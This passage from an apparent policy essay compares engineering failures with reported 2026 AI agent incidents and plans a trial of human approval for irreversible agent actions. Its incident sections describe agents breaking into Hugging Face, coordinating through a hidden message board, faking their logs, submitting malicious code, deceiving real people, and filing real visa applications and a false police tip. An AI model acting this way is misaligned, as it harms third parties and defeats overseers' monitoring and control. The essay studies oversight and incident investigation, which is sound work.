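By September 1994, officials had removed the prescribed joint from the code, before anyone knew what should replace it. Some engineers reinforced joints with extra steel plates, but some of those joints also cracked in the laboratory. SAC's final guidelines, published in 2000, recommended tougher weld metal, removal of the bar under the lower weld and closer inspection. They also included new designs, such as a beam whose plates are trimmed a short distance from the column so that it bends there rather than at the weld.

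American rules now require test evidence for joints in the most demanding steel frames. A joint must keep at least 80% of the beam's strength when the storey leans by 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) in each direction. The tested beam must be at least 90% as deep as the one in the building, so designers cannot repeat the extrapolation from small beams to large ones.

None of the cracked frames collapsed. The old code aimed to prevent collapse in a strong earthquake, so a count of deaths would not have revealed any problem with it. The earthquake disproved a narrower claim about how the frames would survive. Engineers worried that longer or stronger shaking could bring a building down. The sixth step is still incomplete because few frames with the new joints have been through shaking as strong as Northridge's.

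### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a wrong reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. If MCAS had met aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the chance of even one such crash over those flights would have been about 1 in 1,000.

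The software did what its requirements specified, so testing it against them, as DO-178C requires, couldn't have revealed the problem. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem in about one second, begin to correct it about three seconds later and, if necessary, switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions.

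In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported that Boeing's simulator test of this assumption had reproduced the movement that MCAS caused but not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, which divided the pilots' attention. Boeing had also assumed that repeated activations would be no harder to handle than one. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered MCAS more than 20 times without switching off the motor. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

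Whether the MAX conformed is less clear, because the FAA certified it in 2017 partly on incomplete information. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing told regulators that the good record of MCAS on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways. For example, only the tanker's version compared two sensors. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The crashes refute the assumption about pilots' reaction times, but they don't show what a fully informed regulator would have decided.

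The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for every alert a pilot would face during a failure. A law passed in December 2020 directed the FAA to require realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The law also required manufacturers to disclose any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. For the MAX, the FAA required that MCAS compare readings from two sensors and activate only once per event, and that pilots train in a simulator. Airline pilots from several countries tried the new procedures before the aircraft returned to service, which gave better evidence than assumptions about how they would react.

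### The limits of learning from one accident

Both failures had warnings. In 1993, a year before the Northridge earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and Ahmed Husain published laboratory tests in which welded joints of this type often performed poorly. A congressional committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Engineers see many worrying results, and most don't end in disaster, but these warnings look decisive to anyone who knows what followed. An investigator would have to know how often similar warnings had not been followed by a failure to judge whether it was reasonable to set one aside.

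Hindsight also makes it easy to blame whoever acted last. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators did their best with the information they had. They cite Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Some engineers knew about the risk, but NASA and its contractors had gradually come to accept problems that should have stopped a launch, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

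A standard can also be fitted too closely to the last accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The new rules on pilots' reaction times and the changes to MCAS could not have prevented this. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents usually have several contributing causes, and that some happen although every component works as specified. If they are right, a committee that adds one requirement per accident will keep missing organisational problems that contribute to several accidents.

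One accident also doesn't show how common a flaw is. To find out how many steel frames were damaged, Los Angeles had to order inspections in the districts the earthquake hit hardest. Even then, engineers later concluded that many of the small flaws inspectors had counted as earthquake damage had probably been there from the start. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. By that estimate, the few hundred aircraft then in service had only about a 1% chance of a crash in the next 14 weeks, but one crashed. The estimate relied on another guess about pilots, that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds.

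### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

The AI incidents of 2026 are hard to use this way because it is often unclear what standard the system was supposed to meet. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, there was no detailed public standard for isolating a test of their hacking ability. US agencies published their first guidance on this three months later.

OpenAI led the investigation itself. It named the security firm CrowdStrike as one of its outside advisers and asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed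 not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded.

The researchers could therefore work on the first step for part of the period, but they could not examine whether OpenAI had followed its own rules or whether those rules were adequate. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had also restricted the researchers' access to information.

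The available evidence suggests that the response failed as well as the isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents communicating through an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked two weeks later, between 11 and 13 July.

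As with the MAX, a safeguard depended on people recognising what a signal meant. Before blaming the staff, an investigator would want to know how many such alerts they saw in a normal week. The senator's letter cites a report in Time that quotes an OpenAI employee as saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the staff may have become used to them, which would be a problem with the organisation more than with the people on call that day.

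Whether OpenAI broke any rules is now partly a question for a court. State officials had judged that the breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under broader laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. In the lawsuit, the state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs while assuring the public that it kept such tests under constant oversight. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

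OpenAI says it has since introduced stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments. It also monitors its agents' tool use and written reasoning more closely. The company committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. These changes sound sensible, but the fourth step would still require someone to recreate the conditions of June and July and check that the new controls stop the agents, and that staff stop the test when an alert comes.

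### The UK institute's test

On 28 July, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking ability, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. One of the agents, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project.

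AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything, and the relevant rules were mostly AISI's own procedures. Staff made a mistake in carrying out the test. Cyber Daily reports that they set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The procedure itself was also flawed, because staff had assumed that a model trained to behave well wouldn't need explicit instructions not to deceive real people. That flaw would have remained even if they had set up every task correctly.

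AISI went further than most investigators by testing a possible explanation, that the model attacked because it believed the project was part of a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports the results of replaying the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately it often said that an attack would be harmful. This is good evidence that confusion about what was real wasn't the main cause. It doesn't settle whether a direct prohibition would have worked, since telling the model that a person is real doesn't forbid it from attacking them.

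AISI investigated an incident in its own test, and Anthropic investigated its own model and also published an assessment. Both had reasons to be thorough, but each also had an interest in how the blame was divided between the test and the model.

### Anthropic's unintended actions

In July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three break-ins, all involving test environments run by third parties (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

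A search like this can reveal unnoticed cases of the same failure, which a single accident can't. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one per 120 million, but the rate must be much higher among tests in which a model had the opportunity to break into something.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another group of incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

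Anthropic carried out these reviews itself. The models departed from their assigned tasks, but it is less clear whether Anthropic broke an outside rule. Mission Local reports that California's law didn't cover the earlier break-ins either. The White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents only after Anthropic revealed the visa applications.

In response to the July findings, Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by September, while some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Outside testers must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. These requirements address the weakness the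 July incidents shared, but they wouldn't have prevented the visa applications if, as it appears, Anthropic was running that test itself.

### The case for independent investigation

All three organisations decided for themselves how much to investigate and publish. The public learned about the recent cases mainly because developers, victims or government testers chose to disclose them, and the limits OpenAI set left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI argues that governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

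GovAI's other recommendations would help an investigator complete the later steps. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it possible to tell which agent did what. They would also have to write a plan for fixing each failure, and someone would check that they had carried it out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists records that an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of theirs.

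METR similarly called for independently led investigations soon after the breach, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB, Common Dreams reports. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage for it. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, would go further and let an investigating agency require all relevant AI providers to improve their safety and security after an incident at one of them, though only to counter extreme threats to national security.

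Letting one agency both investigate failures and write the rules would make reforms faster, but it might produce worse investigations. The NTSB can recommend rules but not impose them, so in the 737 MAX investigation it could criticise the FAA's guidance without criticising its own work. An agency with both powers would have a reason to conclude that the rules were fine and the developer had broken them.

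The most serious objection, as Hoefer points out, is that a report detailed enough to prevent the next incident, including what engineers knew and when, would also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report, and other developers may now prefer to write less. US law partly solves this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of civil lawsuits for damages while leaving the underlying facts available. GovAI's proposed protection for early and candid reports would have a similar purpose. But if the protection were too broad, developers could avoid responsibility for a failure by admitting it.

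Investigators would also need access to trade secrets and to information that could help attackers. Few people have the necessary expertise, and some of them depend on developers' cooperation for their other work. METR, for example, investigated OpenAI in August and agreed in November to become one of its embedded assessors. This doesn't mean METR's findings are biased, but a public investigator with its own budget and legal powers wouldn't need a developer's permission to investigate.

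Investigations are also slow. The NTSB's commonly take one to two years, and by then an AI developer may have retired the model. Publishing early findings can help, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, when the NTSB issued recommendations less than a year after the first crash.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order directs federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

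The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside is affected, so it is much broader than California's reporting rule. It excludes actions an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both seem to fit. AISI's incident probably does too, even though staff hadn't written down a rule against deceiving people, because the definition includes implicit policies.

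The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Sidhu and colleagues had found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. The agencies have now set up channels for developers to report near misses voluntarily.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the preparation practices. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. AISI's staff had assumed the opposite about well-trained models. Developers should also limit each agent's access to what it needs, run drills, use independent external auditors and have a fast way to shut agents down. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the causes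 and strengthen their controls before resuming.

The agencies wrote this guidance within three months of the Hugging Face breach, and most of it addresses something that went wrong in 2026. That is also its weakness, because the next serious incident may involve customers' agents instead of a developer's tests. The guidance focuses mainly on training and testing, although its practices can apply to deployed agents too. Nobody has yet shown that developers who follow it have fewer incidents.

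The guidance at least gives investigators something to compare a developer's conduct with. They can establish whether a list of permitted network connections was in place on a particular day, but it is much harder to establish whether managers were right to be satisfied with a risk assessment, as they must be before a test starts or resumes. A developer could make the comparison easier by recording, before each test, which practices it was using and in what form.

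NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the new version may have one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. If investigators publish which practices were in place when incidents occurred, NIST could use their findings to decide which practices to keep.

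## Planning the evaluation of an AI safety standard: a worked example

Researchers can learn much more about a safety practice if they plan the study before developers adopt it, while some AI systems still run without it. This example uses a hypothetical requirement that AI agents get a person's approval before any irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a company's customer records. IMDA, Singapore's information and media regulator, gives similar advice in its framework for AI agents. It asks organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether this oversight still works.

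### Whether people notice dangerous requests

The requirement may add little protection, because people often approve things they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught six. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

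Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People did much better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a short simulation of a day's tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those.

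Fatigue probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and many of those deserved a refusal.

A requirement that covers only irreversible actions might avoid much of this fatigue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as editing a file or sending an email. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to rarer and weightier questions, though they may reject plans simply because they prefer another approach. These findings don't show whether the requirement would work, so it is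 a good candidate for a trial.

### The claim and the result that would refute it

| Part of the plan | Choice in this illustration |
|---|---|
| Claim | Human approval of irreversible actions reduces serious incidents per task by at least 20% |
| Harm counted | An irreversible action that the user's original request didn't call for and that causes a loss of at least $1,000 |
| Exposure | Tasks in which the agent has tools that can act irreversibly |
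| Comparison group | The same models and tools with an automated check but no required approval |
| Data holders | The developer for logs and settings, the customers for losses |
| Result against the requirement | A 95% confidence interval for the reduction that lies entirely below 20% |

Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, notes that the right comparison for a standard may be an alternative standard. Many developers could choose an automated check instead of human approval, so the evaluation should measure what approval adds to an automated check. Comparing against agents with no safeguards at all would make the requirement look better, but few organisations would run agents that way.

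The definition of harm has to refer to the original request, because otherwise incidents could go unrecorded when a user had approved the action. In one of Yan's groups, participants set rules in advance for when the assistant had to ask for approval. The assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions in that group, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. A developer that treated every approved action as authorised would record only the other 15.

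"Irreversible" also needs a fixed definition. For example, an action could count as irreversible if no backup or undo function can restore the previous state within a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that deleting something easy to restore is very different from making an irreversible system change. Without a fixed definition, a developer could reduce the number of prompts by classifying fewer actions as irreversible.

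The study should measure exposure in tasks, not irreversible actions, because the requirement changes how many irreversible actions agents carry out. Suppose that without the requirement, agents carry out 1,000 irreversible actions, which cause ten incidents. With it, people also refuse many harmless actions, so agents carry out only 500, which cause eight incidents. The rate per action rises from 1% to 1.6%, even though there are fewer incidents. The study should also record how many useful tasks agents complete, since a requirement could prevent incidents by stopping agents from doing much.

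### How many incidents the study needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test, which can detect an increase in harm as well as a reduction. If *D*₁ is the number of incidents with the requirement and *D*₀ the number without it, then

variance of the log rate ratio ≈ 1/*D*₁ + 1/*D*₀

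The square root of this variance is the standard error from the warehouse example. To give 80% power, the logarithm of the true rate ratio, *R*, must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power):

(ln *R*)² = 2.8² × (1/*D*₁ + 1/*D*₀)

With equal exposure in both groups, *D*₁ is *R* × *D*₀, so

*D*₀ = 7.84 × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)²

For a 20% reduction, *R* is 0.8. The formula gives 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.0498, or 354 incidents without the requirement, and 80% of that, or 283, with it.

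| True reduction | Incidents without approval | Incidents with approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | About 75 |
| 20% | 354 | 283 | About 640 |
| 10% | 1,491 | 1,342 | About 2,800 |
| 5% | 6,117 | 5,811 | About 12,000 |

The formula is a good approximation. For a 60% reduction, it gives 33 incidents in the comparison group, while the table in *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates* gives 30.5.

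The last row may be the most realistic. Anthropic's testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. If approval did no better in real use, researchers would need about 12,000 serious incidents to detect its effect.

A study with 640 incidents could still refute the claim of a 20% reduction. If approval had no effect and each group had about 354 incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a 16% increase to a 14% reduction, which excludes a 20% reduction. An interval from a 5% to a 30% reduction would show that approval reduces incidents, but not whether it reduces them by as much as 20%. The researchers should publish these interpretations before they see any data.

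Suppose agents with only the automated check have one serious incident per 100,000 tasks. Each group would then need about 35 million tasks. A cautious developer might prefer to try the requirement on only one user in ten, but making the groups this unequal would raise the total number of incidents needed from 640 to about 2,100.

Incidents also tend to come in clusters, because one badly configured agent can delete files for dozens of customers overnight. The plan has to settle in advance how to count such cases, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If clustering doubles the variance, the study needs twice as many incidents. Clustering can affect small experiments too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports 960 approval decisions, but only 80 people made them, so one careless reviewer could account for 12 of them.

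Many users also avoid approvals. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. If half the users in the trial got around the requirement, a 20% reduction could shrink to 10%, and the trial would need more than four times as many incidents.

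The researchers should still keep users who turn approvals off in their assigned group. These users may be doing riskier work, so removing them would leave a more cautious group and make the requirement look better than it is. Keeping them also lets the researchers measure what matters to a regulator: what happens when a standard requires approval and people respond as they normally do.

The trial cannot practically measure whether the requirement reduces catastrophic harm, because detecting even a halving would take about 75 catastrophes. If the requirement prevented every catastrophe, a test at the 5% significance level would still need at least six among the agents without it, because a five-to-zero split would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The trial therefore has to count smaller incidents, and the evaluation needs a separate argument that approval would also prevent large ones.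 That argument is weakest if an agent disguises what it is doing, since a person who would refuse to let it delete a database may still approve a harmful action that looks routine.

### Choosing who gets the requirement

Random assignment is the best way to make the two groups comparable. In Anthropic's data, users had chosen their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the groups may have differed from the start, perhaps because people with more sensitive systems preferred manual approval. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the percentage for that mode would be lower even if the true rates of harm were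 equal.

A developer could randomise by task, user or organisation. Randomising by task lets researchers compare the same person with and without approval prompts, but people who get a prompt on some tasks may assume that the others are safe. Randomising by user avoids this, but colleagues often share files and settings, so one person's approvals could protect someone in the comparison group. For business customers, randomising by organisation is probably best, despite the loss of precision.

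Assignment has to stay random throughout the trial. Yan at first assigned participants to three groups at random, but later recruited more people for only one group to bring its size closer to the others'. People who join a study later may differ from those who joined earlier, so Yan also reported the results for the original random sample. A developer that added volunteers to only one group halfway through a trial would have the same problem.

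A developer that is unwilling to leave half its customers without the requirement can introduce it in stages. Anthropic did something similar with its automated check, which became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 while large businesses still had to opt in. But Anthropic set the order by plan, and large businesses differ from hobbyists in many other ways. A better design would randomly divide, say, 400 customer organisations into four waves and apply the requirement to one more wave each month. For three months, some organisations would have the requirement while others waited, and after that all would have it.

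Researchers should compare each new wave with the organisations still waiting, not with earlier waves. If people approve more carelessly after a few months, the first wave's incident rate will rise, and comparing later waves with it would make the requirement look more effective than it is. Staggering also lets researchers see whether fatigue makes incidents more common as each wave gets used to the prompts.

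Comparing jurisdictions could miss the requirement's effect, although it looks like the cheapest option because state laws already start at different dates. Suppose that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which start a year apart, had both included the approval requirement. A difference-in-differences study would compare the change in incidents in California during 2026 with the change in New York. But a handful of developers supply most of the agents in both states, and they are unlikely to maintain a separate product for each. If these developers introduced approvals everywhere when California's law took effect in January 2026, incidents might fall from 10 to 8 per million tasks in both states. The study would find no effect, although the requirement had reduced incidents by 20%. When New York's law took effect a year later, incidents there would not change, which would seem to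 confirm that the requirement doesn't work.

State comparisons could work better for rules about organisations that use AI in one place, such as hospitals or schools. Each state has many of them, and a hospital in New York has little reason to follow a California rule. Researchers would still need comparable incident reports from before the law took effect.

### Sharing data between competitors

No single organisation has all the data. A developer knows which model an agent used, which prompts appeared and what the user clicked. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers who build their own agents on its models. It often can't tell whether a trade that an agent ordered went through, or whether a person at the customer's company later reviewed it. The customer usually knows these things, but may not want to disclose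 that its agent lost $50,000.

Users who approved a mistake may also be less willing to report it than users whose agent acted alone, which would make approval look more effective than it is. To avoid this, researchers could search both groups' logs in the same way and survey a random sample of users about losses. The people who judge whether an event was a serious incident shouldn't know which group it came from.

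Graydon and Holloway suggested easing companies' worries about confidentiality with a trusted broker that would collect data from firms, remove identifying details and pass the results to researchers under agreed conditions. The car industry already has such a broker. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes a programme, known as PARTS, in which carmakers and the agency voluntarily share data through an independent third party, the non-profit MITRE.

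PARTS can answer questions that no carmaker could answer alone. Its study of automatic emergency braking combined carmakers' records of which vehicles had the system with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Competing carmakers also work on the analysis together. One employee each from General Motors and NHTSA led the methods group for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), and staff from Ford, Honda, Hyundai and other carmakers contributed.

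An AI broker could similarly combine developers' logs with customers' records of losses, but with fewer companies taking part, each one's figures would be harder to hide. If there were only two developers, each could subtract its own incidents from the published total and learn the other's. The broker might have to publish only the estimated effect of the requirement and let a few outside researchers check the underlying data on its premises. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable arrangement in which some auditors see sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

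Voluntary sharing also lets a developer that expects bad results stay out. A regulator could make participation a condition of some benefit, such as the legal presumption of conformity in the EU.

### Withholding a safeguard

Withholding a safeguard would be wrong if researchers already knew it worked. Here there is real doubt about whether it does, and the comparison group would still have the automated check. A trial could also exclude agents that control medical equipment or power grids, where a single incident might kill someone. The result would then be less applicable to those uses, which may be the ones regulators care about most.

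Consent is a harder problem. Yan had no access to an ethics board, but the participants agreed to take part and the simulated assistant couldn't touch a real account. An agent in a real trial might email a customer's private records to a stranger, and the people in those records would not have agreed to take part. An independent committee should therefore review the plan and monitor the results during the trial. It needs a rule, set in advance, for stopping the trial if one group is clearly suffering more harm. The rule has to require stronger evidence at early checks, because repeatedly testing against the usual 5% threshold would make a false alarm much more likely.

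Researchers can learn part of the answer without exposing anyone to danger. As in Anthropic's experiment, a developer could occasionally show users a fake dangerous request that does nothing when approved. This would measure whether people read the prompts and would suit the regular audits of oversight that IMDA recommends, but it would not show how many real incidents approval prevents. Users who knew about the fake requests might read more carefully. That would be a benefit if the fakes continued after the trial, but if they stopped, the trial would overstate how carefully people read afterwards.

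### Getting an answer before the model is gone

A developer whose agents run a million eligible tasks a day could complete the 71 million tasks in about ten weeks. One whose agents run 50,000 a day would need almost four years and would replace its model several times in that period. The trial could continue through these changes because it estimates the effect of approval rather than a model's failure rate, which may differ between versions. Researchers can keep users in the same groups when a new model arrives, calculate the rate ratio separately for each version and then combine the ratios.

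This works only if approval has a similar effect on each version, which researchers should check. An agent that makes fewer obvious mistakes may leave only subtle ones that people are bad at catching. It can be worth measuring an effect again as the product changes. In cars, for example, PARTS found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in vehicles from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, according to WardsAuto.

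### Writing the review into the standard

Standards bodies already schedule reviews. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, when its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. In the United States, a standard loses its status as an American National Standard if nobody revises or reaffirms it within ten years. Reviewers mostly consider whether people use the standard and whether the text is up to date, so a standard could pass every review without anyone checking whether it reduces harm. NHTSA set a closer precedent when it decided in advance to keep re-evaluating the third brake light for about ten years by measuring rear impacts.

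A fixed review date may come too late for AI. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they stop being true. Similarly, the standard could require a review of the approval requirement after two years, after 640 serious incidents, or when agents start doing a kind of work that the trial didn't cover, whichever comes first. It could also specify what the committee must do after each result. If the trial refuted the claimed 20% reduction, for example, the committee would have to withdraw the requirement or publish its reasons for keeping it.

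Lane's report comes closest to a general proposal for evaluating AI standards in this way. An earlier version appeared as *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2025). Lane recommends that independent evaluators start with a feasibility study, collect data before a standard takes effect and compare the results with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Lane says nobody has applied this approach to AI standards or to standards in general, although research on OHSAS 18001 used some of the same methods.

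The proposal isn't nearly specific enough about safety for the approval trial. Its detailed examples are about combining records from different databases, and its goals include faster innovation and lower costs as well as trustworthy AI. Lane calls adoption "the main outcome of interest", because a standard can't achieve anything if nobody uses it. But organisations could adopt the approval requirement and click "yes" every time, so adoption alone wouldn't show that the requirement improves safety. Lane also writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", which assumes part of what an evaluation should test.

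Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. The difference may be smaller for software, since a developer can change a default setting for a random half of its users at little cost. Most of the money would go on finding incidents, judging them and protecting the data. As a rough guide to how much it might be worth spending on evaluation, Lane cites a federal task force that wanted $5 million a year for outside evaluation of a proposed AI research programme, or about 1% of the programme's budget of $2.6 billion over six years.
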